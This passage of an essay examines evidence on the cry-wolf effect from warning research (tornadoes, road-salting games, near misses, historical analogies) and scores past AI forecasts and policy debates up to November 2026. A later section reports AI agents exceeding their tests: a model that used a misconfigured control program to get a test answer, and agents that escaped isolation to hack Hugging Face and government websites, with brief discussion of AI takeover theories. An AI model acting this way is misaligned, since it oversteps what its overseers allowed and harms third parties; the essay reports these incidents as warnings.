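Experimenters can give some people more false alarms than others and see how each group responds to the next warning. Field researchers can compare places where false alarms are common with places where they are rarer. A single historical case doesn't allow such a comparison, since nobody can observe how a British prime minister who had never heard of swine flu would have responded to Covid in February 2020.

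### Alarms in the laboratory

The Israeli psychologist Shlomo Breznitz did the pioneering experiments, which he described in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, measured signs of fear such as their heart rate, and then cancelled the shock. When he threatened them again, they reacted less strongly. This resembles Sadat's story about Dayan and the 1973 mobilisation, but the experiments measured fear, and people who are less afraid may still take cover. It was also fairly reasonable for the volunteers to believe Breznitz less the second time.

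*Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* reports an experiment in which alarms interrupted 138 students working on a demanding task. Either 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were real. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so when a quarter were real, they responded to about a quarter of all alarms.

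Matching the share of alarms answered to the share that are real is usually a mistake. Suppose that 25 of 100 alarms are real and nobody can tell which. A person who answers 25 of them at random will catch about six real ones and miss 19. She should answer all 100 if a one in four chance is enough to justify a response, and none if it isn't. People who respond less to an unreliable alarm have learned something true about it. They go wrong only if they stop responding when the chance that an alarm is real is still high enough to justify a response.

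LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, tested this with a game that had a known threshold for taking precautions. LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, gives the details. In the game, students ran a company that kept roads free of ice for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night in imaginary money. If they didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, they lost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze was at least 20 percent.

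Most of the students got advice from a computer program. LeClerc varied how readily the program recommended salt, and he also told some students the probability of a freeze. He dropped 34 people, mainly for implausible answers or for salting every night, which left 354. The costs below are $1,000 for each night with salt and $5,000 times the chance of a freeze for each night without it.

| Program advised salt when the chance of a freeze was at least | Nights it advised salt | Share that were false alarms | Freezes without a warning, out of 18 | Average nightly cost, advice only | Average nightly cost, advice and probability |
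|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 68% | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% | 45 | 64% | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% | 30 | 60% | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% | 15 | 53% | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students who got the most false alarms made the worst decisions. With advice alone, they did no better than a separate group who got no advice. LeClerc calls this a false alarm effect, but the program was also giving them bad advice. On 11 of the 56 nights when it recommended salt, the chance of a freeze was below 20 percent and salt was not worth the money, so students had good reason to learn to ignore some of its recommendations.

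The fairer comparison is between the groups with thresholds of 20 and 30 percent. Raising the threshold reduced false alarms slightly, but it didn't significantly improve the students' decisions, their trust or their willingness to follow the advice. Telling them the probability helped much more. At the 20 percent threshold it saved about $59 a night, and the students followed the advice more often. None of the four groups given only advice did as well as someone who salted every night without looking at the forecast, because salting every night would have cost only $1,000.

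The false alarm rates ranged only from 53 to 68 percent, so the experiment can't show how people would treat a program that was nearly always right. Stating the probability also had a disadvantage in an earlier version of the game, where the penalty was $6,000 and salt was worth buying if the chance of a freeze was about 17 percent or more. When the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because many of them thought a chance of one in five was too small to bother with. People may also be less likely to act on a warning of an unlikely catastrophe if it honestly states the low probability.

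### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that nobody observes a tornado in the warned area while the warning is in force. This proportion, which forecasters call the false-alarm ratio, varies from place to place. If the cry-wolf effect is real, people should take less notice of warnings where the ratio is higher.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with a higher false-alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. They used records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and controlled for factors such as tornado strength. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent and expected injuries by 14 to 32 percent. They concluded that the National Weather Service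 could not save lives by warning of more tornadoes if this meant issuing more false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter counted casualties but did not observe how people responded to warnings. The false-alarm ratio may be higher where tornadoes are brief and hard to detect, and residents there may also have more trouble seeing them coming. In that case, people could die more often even if they had not ignored any warnings.

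Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, used a large regional survey to study whether trust links the accuracy of tornado warnings to people's responses. People who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the National Weather Service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter after a hypothetical warning. Respondents' opinions of the agency's accuracy partly reflected its actual record. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust, so forecasters who warn less often to protect their credibility may lose it anyway. The survey measured what people said they would do, which doesn't always match what they do.

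For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had actually done during severe weather. Between 2008 and 2010 they telephoned households within about a month of 17 severe weather events and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with a higher false-alarm ratio were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The figures imply that the odds of acting were about a third lower in a county where 80 percent of warnings were false than in one where 60 percent were.

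The people interviewed didn't seem to know how many false alarms they had been getting. About 65 percent rated the frequency at 1 or 2 on a scale of 10, although the official false alarm ratio was above half in most of the areas. Those who thought false alarms were common were no less likely to act. One would expect people to notice false alarms before being discouraged by them.

The main result is also open to doubt. Only 11 percent of the households that Trainor and colleagues tried gave an interview, and 31 percent of the people interviewed were over 65, compared with 13 percent of the local population. The researchers also had only one false-alarm ratio for each county. Although they interviewed 804 people, they were comparing only 17 counties, and a few unusual ones could have produced the pattern. They advise considerable caution.

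Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, did not find that false alarms made people less likely to act on tornado warnings. In 2016 they ran four online surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes kill the most Americans. On average, 87 or 88 percent of the warnings in respondents' counties had been false, but respondents guessed about 39 percent. The actual false alarm rate did not predict whether they had acted on a past warning. People who thought false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted, with the odds rising about 8 percent for every ten percentage points in their estimate.

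The survey's failure to find an effect is probably not just due to a lack of data. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that a 20-point rise in the ratio is unlikely to have lowered the odds of acting by more than about 12 percent, whereas Trainor and colleagues' figures imply a drop of a third. But Lim and colleagues relied on people's memories of storms that might have happened years earlier, and nearly a third of the people lived in counties where every warning had been false. The two surveys contradict each other, and neither is good enough to settle whether false alarms make people less likely to act.

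Lim and colleagues asked people how a false alarm would affect them. Of the respondents, 58 percent agreed that they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, and 44 percent that they would be more critical of them. Many evidently agreed with both, which is reasonable. Respondents also reported far more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger.

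Research on other hazards mostly gives weak support to the cry-wolf effect. According to Trainor and colleagues, much of the research on hurricanes and floods found no such effect, and LeClerc cites evidence that most people who evacuate unnecessarily for a hurricane would evacuate again. False alarms probably reduce people's response somewhat in some places, but none of these studies shows that people stop listening to warnings altogether.

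Belief in the cry-wolf effect can do harm whether or not the effect is real. Mackie (2016), in *'Deaf Ears'*, points out that agencies may play down a flood or bushfire, or delay a warning about it, because they worry that the public will get tired of warnings.

### Near misses

Trainor and colleagues asked people what a false alarm was. The most common kind of answer, given by 41 percent, was a justified warning that did not come true, for instance because the tornado went another way. Many people would call this a near miss, an event that could easily have been a disaster but did little harm because of luck.

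In 2008 Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published experiments on how people judge near misses. Participants assessed the manager of an unmanned space mission. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure only by chance in a third. Participants rated the manager whose mission narrowly escaped failure about as highly as the one whose mission succeeded, and much more highly than the one whose mission failed.

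In another experiment, participants controlled an imaginary Mars rover and decided whether to drive when a storm might damage it. Those who heard that rovers had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. They seem to have felt safer because of the near misses, without believing that a storm was less likely.

NASA had made this mistake with real spacecraft. Hot gas damaged the seals on several shuttle flights before Challenger, and some managers came to regard the damage as acceptable because those flights all landed safely. The landings were some evidence that the shuttle could survive damaged seals, but people should have been more worried that the seals were not working as designed.

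Near misses don't always make people complacent. In later work on hurricanes, Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin found that the effect depended on how the near miss was described. People who heard only that a house had come through earlier storms undamaged were less inclined to protect it, while those reminded how close the damage had come, such as a tree falling on a neighbour's car, were more cautious. A historian who records only that nothing happened can therefore make readers complacent, even if the account is accurate.

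### Munich and Vietnam

Most of this research was on people who had seen a warning fail, but the suspicion about AI concerns people who have only read about past threats.

Thomas Gilovich ran the best-known experiment on this in 1981. He asked political science students to advise the United States on an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive country was threatening a small democratic neighbour. Some read a version with small reminders of the Second World War, in which refugees were fleeing in railway boxcars and officials held a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. In the other version, the refugees were in small boats and the briefing was in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

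None of these details was relevant to what the United States should do, yet the students whose version recalled the Second World War recommended a stronger intervention. Many Americans had learned from the 1938 Munich agreement, in which Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia, that governments should resist an aggressor early, and from Vietnam that they should be slow to get involved. The two groups gave similar answers when Gilovich asked how much the crisis resembled each war, which suggests that the students didn't know the details had affected them.

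Gilovich's experiment is the closest evidence there is that the past case people have in mind changes what they want done about a new threat. But it was one small experiment with students who faced no consequences, and direct replications are hard to find. Gilovich also planted resemblances to past cases in the new crisis, whereas a reader of history is more likely to see a list of old cases and then apply it to a new threat.

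Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell whether a historical analogy shapes people's views or reflects views they already hold. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Howard Schuman and Cheryl Rieger asked Americans whether Iraq's invasion of Kuwait was more like Hitler's aggression or Vietnam. Those who chose Hitler were more willing to fight, but they may have chosen Hitler because they already wanted to fight.

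Knowing that a set of cases is one-sided does little to stop it from biasing people's judgment. In 1996 Lyle Brenner, Derek Koehler and Amos Tversky published experiments in which people read about a legal dispute and predicted what a jury would decide. Some participants read only one side's arguments and knew that the other side's were missing. They still leaned towards the side they had read, and they were more confident than people who had read both. When the experimenters had them think about how strong the missing arguments were, the bias shrank but did not disappear. A reader of a book about overreactions may therefore draw too strong a conclusion from it, even if the author says on the first page that he left out the real threats.

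### Likenesses and differences

Richard Neustadt, who co-wrote the swine flu study, and the historian Ernest May proposed a remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They advise officials to begin by writing down what is known about the present situation, what is unclear and what people are presuming. If someone then suggests an analogy, the official lists how it resembles the present situation and how it differs before using it to argue for anything. They also recommend asking what new evidence would make people give up a presumption, which they call Alexander's question, after the flu adviser of 1976.

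The most important analogy in March 1976 was the 1918 pandemic. The similarities were alarming because a related virus was again spreading among healthy young soldiers. But the death rate at Fort Dix was low, no second outbreak had occurred, and doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu. If officials had listed these differences alongside the similarities, they might still have ordered the vaccine but waited to promise it to everyone.

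The method makes people examine the analogies they think of, but it doesn't help them remember others. An official who can think only of false alarms could fill in both lists honestly for each one and still never consider Armero.

Nobody seems to have tested whether officials who use the method make better decisions. Neustadt and May supported it with case histories, many of them chosen because the decisions had gone badly. Anyone who knows how a decision turned out can easily list the differences that mattered.

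Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tested a related method in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007). They asked experts to predict what people had decided in eight real conflicts. Experts who used only their own judgment were right 32 percent of the time, little better than guessing. Other experts listed as many similar cases as they could, rated how similar each one was, and noted how it had ended. The predictions the researchers derived from these lists were right 46 percent of the time. Accuracy rose to 60 percent among experts who could think of at least two similar cases and had direct experience of the closest one.

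Green and Armstrong's results are encouraging, but their experts were forecasting what the parties to a conflict would do. An official deciding how much to spend on an uncertain danger has a harder task. The method also needs similar past cases with known outcomes, and for some threats there may be none.

### What voters reward

An official who believes a warning may still do nothing, because voters may not reward him for acting. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) compared county votes in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with federal disaster spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had spent more on relief, but not where it had spent more on preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

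If they are right, a president who cares mainly about the next election will prepare too little even if he estimates every threat correctly. A better collection of historical cases might not have changed the minds of the Colombian officials who feared a needless evacuation at Ruiz.

Healy and Malhotra's study was observational, and the government doesn't hand out relief money at random. Voters may also never have heard of the preparation grants, or may have been unable to tell the useful ones from the waste. Even so, their finding supports a serious alternative to the theory that officials fail to act because they remember false alarms. The two explanations can also combine, since an official who fears ridicule for preparing needlessly has learned from a false alarm that the public will not forgive one.

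The theories suggest different remedies. If officials misjudge threats because they know only about overreactions, they need to read about missed warnings and averted threats too. If voters don't reward prevention, officials need some protection from political backlash. A trigger agreed in advance might provide this, because an official who had publicly promised to act on certain evidence could more easily defend doing so when it appeared.

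### From tornadoes to a new kind of threat

By late 2026 nobody seems to have published an experiment that directly tests how learning about past alarms affects what people want done about AI. Researchers would need to show some people false alarms about technology, others warnings that were ignored, and others a fair mixture of both, then ask what they wanted governments or developers to do about AI. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three related survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read about AI as a threat to human survival became more worried about catastrophe, and no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This suggests that a warning can raise concern, at least for the few minutes of a survey, but the participants weren't reading about past alarms.

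Research on tornado warnings is an uncertain guide to how people respond to warnings about AI. A tornado warning usually expires within an hour, so people soon find out whether it was right. Warnings of extinction from AI can't be checked so quickly, so critics who accuse AI researchers of crying wolf often have to rely on false alarms that other people raised about other things. People who have stopped trusting a weather forecaster may still trust a doctor, and the tornado studies don't show whether false alarms about one hazard make people doubt a different source's warning about another. The road salt experiment doesn't show this either, because its students were learning about one computer program and one hazard.

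Some tornado warnings also prove right, which reminds people why they take shelter. People have no such reminders for a disaster that has never happened, so false alarms about it could damage their trust more. Carnation, a small town in Washington State, has sirens to warn residents if a dam upstream fails. The dam has never failed, but the sirens have gone off by mistake several times. One resident told Nautilus that if she heard them now, she would feel a rush of panic and then wait while she tried to find out whether the alarm was real.

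A false alarm about an extreme threat can also leave people more frightened. In January 2018 an emergency message warned people in Hawaii of an incoming ballistic missile, and officials took 38 minutes to correct it. According to UCI News, researchers who analysed more than a million tweets found that many people remained anxious after they knew the alert was false. Tweets can't show whether those people would respond faster to another alert.

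A family can shelter from a tornado in a few minutes without anyone's permission, but a government that wants to restrict AI developers needs laws, inspectors and political support. Governments can pay experts to check a warning, which should make them rely less on their general impression of past alarms. They also have to worry about voters and rival countries, which participants in the road salt experiment did not.

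Gilovich's students faced a task more like the one governments face with AI, because they were advising on a single new crisis without feedback. The near-miss experiments probably apply to AI better than the tornado studies too, since people can have a lucky escape from a new technology as easily as from an old one. Nobody died when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. If Dillon and Tinsley are right, people who hear only that nobody died will worry less than people who also hear what the agents could have done next.

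## Warnings about AI and the reasons given for acting or waiting

Earlier warnings about AI are the closest comparison for a new one, and there are now enough of them for a rough scorecard. A fair scorecard would include only claims that were specific, gave a date and have a known outcome, regardless of who made them.

Most of what people call warnings about AI is advice on what to do in case something happens, not a prediction that it will. Someone who recommends a smoke alarm hasn't predicted a fire, and a year without a fire doesn't prove him wrong. Critics of AI warnings often confuse precaution with prediction, though campaigners who write as if disaster were certain share the blame.

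### Dangerous models that did no harm

In December 2024 the New York Times journalist Kevin Roose said that AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem, because companies kept releasing new systems and the world had not ended. People often cite GPT-2, an OpenAI program that could continue a piece of text fairly convincingly. In February 2019 OpenAI released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, spam and impersonation. Headlines called the model too dangerous to release. OpenAI then released larger versions in stages, and the full model that November, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

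OpenAI had said that misuse was possible, called the staged release an experiment and admitted that it might be the wrong decision, so it made no prediction that can be scored. The delay was probably unnecessary as a precaution, but it did little harm, since researchers lost only nine months' use of the model. The alarm was also more premature than false, because people do use later models to write scams and spam.

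An open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but it didn't name a date for catastrophe. No laboratory stopped, and much more powerful models followed without a catastrophe, so humanity didn't need the pause to survive the next three years. The signatories also wanted time to prepare for later systems, and nobody can yet say how useful that time would have been.

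Some early proposals to regulate AI by computing power have held up less well. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed outside audits and strict security for models trained with at least 10^23 calculations. It also wanted developers to pause work on such models, or even withdraw them, if they could not show the models were trustworthy. Meta had already passed that threshold with Llama 2, which anyone could download. The European Union set a threshold 100 times higher for its rules on "systemic risk", and by mid-2025 developers had trained more than 30 models above it.

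None of these thresholds was a prediction that the next model to cross it would be dangerous. They resemble the 2009 vaccine contracts, which took effect once a virus had spread far enough. Computing power is easy to measure, as spread was, but it is only loosely related to harm. Governments would probably have overreacted if they had adopted the 2023 proposal in full.

Specific predictions of catastrophe that have failed are hard to find. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that AI might surpass people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can show that he was wrong before 2043. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to give dates, which keeps him from being proved wrong but also from building a record of correct predictions.

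Dario Amodei came closer to a testable claim in July 2023, when he told a Senate subcommittee that within two or three years AI might supply the steps that most people are missing to carry out a large biological attack. No such attack has happened in the three years since. But he was warning about a capability, and in May 2025 Anthropic tightened its safeguards because it could no longer rule out that its newest model had that capability. The warning could still turn out to be a false alarm or an averted threat.

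### Deepfakes in the elections of 2024

The World Economic Forum's survey of experts in January 2024 ranked misinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years, and many commentators expected AI fakes to disrupt that year's elections. In one attempt that January, a political consultant sent thousands of New Hampshire voters a recorded call in which an AI copy of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. Regulators later fined him $6 million.

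The effects were much smaller than people had feared. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during the year's major elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 known election deepfakes and found that half had no deceptive purpose. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

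The warning about AI fakes in the 2024 elections is the clearest false alarm about AI so far. Regulators banned AI voices in unsolicited calls that February, and technology companies promised to watch for fakes, which may have averted part of the threat. But Kapoor and Narayanan's findings suggest that these measures deserve little of the credit, because fakes made without AI would have worked nearly as well. The 2024 result doesn't show what effect better fakes will have in later elections.

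### Forecasts that came too early

*Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) collects failed predictions by people who expected too much of AI. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. The site classifies its entries as falsified or open and has no category for predictions that came true.

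AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled 5 of its 11 forecasts by September. Only one had come true, the forecast that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, write 90 percent of code by 2025, be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and join the workforce as agents that year. The site picks the loudest predictions, which are probably less reliable than quieter ones. Three of the four misses came from heads of AI companies (Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman), who had products to promote as well as dangers to warn about.

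The most persistent critic of such forecasts is Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. He thinks society should work much harder on AI safety, but in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* he argues that people who announced that AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can) was imminent were badly wrong and made matters worse. He says they gave AI companies free publicity and persuaded the American government that the technology was vital to national survival. He also fears that nobody will listen when real AGI arrives.

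Marcus's charge that the forecasts had failed was premature, because many of the people he had in mind expected AGI around 2027 or later. Some of his own forecasts are also unresolved. In the summer of 2025 he listed a dozen or so weaknesses of language models, such as false statements and illegal chess moves, and wrote that it "beggars belief" that developers would fix them all within 24 to 36 months. That period ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

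The charge that the warnings backfired is harder to assess. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*, claims that venture capitalists hand over billions more each time somebody says that AI will kill everyone. Investment and alarm have grown together, but better models would have increased both anyway. His point about governments is stronger, because a politician who believes that AI will be enormously powerful may well try to get it first. A warning that had this effect could still be true.

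### Forecasts that came too late

Most professional forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress instead. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave about a 9 percent chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave it about 2 percent. Google DeepMind's system reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

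The institute has since set up a regular panel, and in 2026 it said that the median expert still seemed to be substantially underestimating progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares some of the panel's forecasts with what happened. Most members expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80 percent reliability, software tasks that take a person three hours. AI did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and they passed $100 billion in July. Todd, who was on the panel, also underestimated progress. He predicted a score of 32 percent on a very hard mathematics test by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

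The largest miss concerns unsolved mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a "Millennium"-type problem in about 2054. An OpenAI system appears to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians may need years to confirm the solution. Marcus had called a forecast of such progress "pure fantasy".

Todd says that only the company leaders were generally too optimistic, and not by much. Anyone who assumed that what they promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months would have done well. This assessment is more favorable than the Ledger's score of one in five, because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a miss. Strict scoring is fair to people who have to plan for a date, but it is less useful for judging whether a forecaster understands where the technology is going.

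Todd has long argued that AGI might come soon. His best examples are tests with clear right answers, which suit AI. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania bases an argument on this gap between test results and economic effects. He accepts that people who said AI would improve very fast were right, but says this does not make predictions that it will transform the world more credible, and he asks where the growth and the job losses are.

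Hanania is right that the two records are separate. People who foresaw better models have shown that they understand models, but that doesn't make them experts on economies or wars. The 2022 tournament also supports this view. Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had little relation to how much they worried about extinction, so neither the worriers nor the sceptics have earned extra trust by being better forecasters.

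### The revisions of November 2026

On 5 November METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, published its findings after examining Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks. Its researchers concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They would not have been surprised by a figure from 1.3 to 3 times. They guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Anthropic staff had said in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, but METR gave those answers very little weight.

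Several well-known forecasters then changed their minds. The group behind the scenario *AI 2027* had already done so more than once. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027. The group considered that the most likely single year, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it had a 50% chance of arriving, were somewhat later. That December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported this as a delay to a "doom timeline".

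In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecast dates slightly earlier and said they felt somewhat more confident. Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI to surpass human AI researchers during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed it down. They now estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of reaching that figure by November below 4 percent. The assumption they had made more cautious in December 2025 seems to have caused the error.

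How wrong they were depends on METR's figure. METR's main index showed a speed-up of 1.9. If AI accounts for four fifths of the extra 0.9, it multiplies the pace by about 1.7. If the true speed-up is 1.3, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives 1.24. That would match the forecast of the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected between 1.15 and 1.3 this year, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the overall speed-up falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included.

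The blogger thezvi also thinks that these forecasters should have moved months earlier. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR reported. But it was reasonable to discount a company's claims about its own products and wait for an outsider. thezvi's later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, adds that some people are now going too far and treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a serious possibility. These forecasts have moved a lot in a year and could easily move again.

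### Agents that left their tests

Researchers have warned for well over a decade that an AI system pursuing a narrow goal might take steps nobody had approved, such as acquiring extra resources or getting around controls. They rarely gave dates, so the rule excludes most of these warnings from the score. But the mechanism they described was quite specific, and OpenAI saw a small example of it in a hacking test it described in September 2024. The target computer had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control program, and used it to start a new copy of the target that revealed the answer.

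In the summer of 2026, besides the July break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents hacked into several websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026).

The warnings about unapproved behaviour were right, and OpenAI had one of them in its own files. It took the danger seriously enough to try to isolate its test agents, but the isolation failed, so this was at least partly a missed warning.

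We can learn less from the incidents about whether AI will try to take control from people. An agent that breaks out of a test to get a better score is doing what somebody asked it to do, but badly, and engineers may learn to prevent that. A system that sought power for its own purposes might behave similarly at first. The incidents are some evidence for the theory that AI will try to take control, because it predicted them, but so did more ordinary theories about careless training and weak security.

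### The score so far

| Forecast | Due | What has happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | It didn't | Too early |
| AI fakes disrupt elections | 2024 | Little measurable effect | False alarm |
| AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | It wasn't | Too early |
| An AI Olympiad gold is very unlikely (2 to 9 percent) | 2025 | AI reached the standard | Too cautious |
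| AI solves a Millennium-type problem | About 2054 | AI apparently did in 2026 | Too late, if the proof holds |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too late |
| AI is unlikely to speed up AI research 1.7 times (under 4 percent) | November 2026 | METR's estimate implies it has | Probably too cautious |
| AI makes large biological attacks much easier | 2025 to 2026 | No attack, and the capability is in dispute | Undecided |
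| Developers won't fix all the weaknesses on Marcus's list | 2027 to 2028 | | Undecided |
| AI kills everyone | 2030 | | Undecided |

These are chosen examples, so the totals mean little. Nearly all the forecasts that have been resolved are about what AI can do or how much people will pay for it, while the forecasts of large-scale disaster are nearly all unresolved. AI's own record therefore can't supply a base rate for warnings of catastrophe, and people who cite it as proof that such warnings are always wrong, or always right, are relying on forecasts about capabilities and spending.

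Some of the open forecasts can be checked soon. Paul Christiano, a leading safety researcher who recently joined OpenAI's board, gives a one in three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, and Daniel Kokotajlo puts it above 50 percent.

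thezvi, in *AI #194*, predicts that if 2027 passes quietly, people will call everyone who raised the possibility discredited. He thinks the forecasters should lose some credibility, about as much as the election analyst Nate Silver would have lost if Hillary Clinton had won in 2016 after he gave Donald Trump a real chance.

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose a sceptic puts Christiano's scenario at 1 percent. A quiet year is then 99 percent likely if the sceptic is right and 67 percent likely if Christiano is, so it favours the sceptic by about 1.5 to 1. A listener who had trusted them equally should then trust the sceptic 60 percent to 40. If the scenario came true, it would favour Christiano by 33 to 1, though few people would then be comparing forecasts.

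Christiano's estimate also assumes that nobody slows down. If companies pause and nothing terrible happens, the estimate will remain untested, and both sides will probably claim they were right.

### Waiting for evidence

The International AI Safety Report, written by about 100 experts under Yoshua Bengio with the backing of some 30 governments, says officials face an "evidence dilemma". Measures based on thin evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but waiting for strong evidence may leave society unprepared, and after a sudden leap in capabilities it may be too late to do anything. The report doesn't say which error is worse, but it describes policies that avoid a single early choice, such as measures that take effect when particular evidence appears, or a requirement that developers show a model is safe before releasing it.

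In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell value evidence but argue that officials who demand too much of it before regulating will systematically neglect some risks. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more research because it delayed regulation, and the three researchers think that demands for evidence about AI can do the same.

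Tobacco and fossil fuels turned out to be dangerous, so these examples have the same selection bias as a list of failed alarms. Someone who asked for more evidence about saccharin in 1977 would have been right. An industry's motive for demanding proof also doesn't show whether its product is harmful.

Their recommendations don't depend on the history, however. They list 15 goals for governments that want better evidence, including registering powerful models, requiring reports of incidents, giving outsiders access and protecting whistleblowers. Governments need little evidence of risk to justify such measures. The measures would also help a sceptic, who could point to the results if nothing alarming turned up.

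METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows why officials can't just wait for the evidence to appear. It discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but then the public will never see the best evidence that AI is speeding up its own development, and a government that insists on published proof will wait indefinitely. Inspectors who could read the data in confidence would solve much of this problem.

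Narayanan and Kapoor make the best case against drastic action in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think estimates of the chance of catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy, and that economies will absorb AI over decades, as factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. They also argue that confining powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, because a single failure or theft could do enormous damage. They prefer to build resilience through stronger defences against cyberattacks, disease and fraud, and better information about how people use AI. Most of these measures would be useful whichever forecasts prove right.

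They use history to argue about how fast change will come, not to show that people always panic. Their argument would be weaker if change came much faster than they expect, because hospitals and power companies need years to improve their defences. The METR result is a reason to worry about that, although AI's small effect on jobs and growth so far is a reason to think they are right.

In California, a demand for evidence delayed AI regulation but did not prevent it. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to have safety plans, audits and a way to shut the models down. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models and was not based on evidence about how AI was developing. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and their report drew lessons from tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies had known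 more than the public did. A year to the day after the veto, he signed a law that left out some of the bill's stronger requirements. The new law will generate evidence by making large developers publish their safety policies and report serious incidents.

### Why Anthropic dropped a promise

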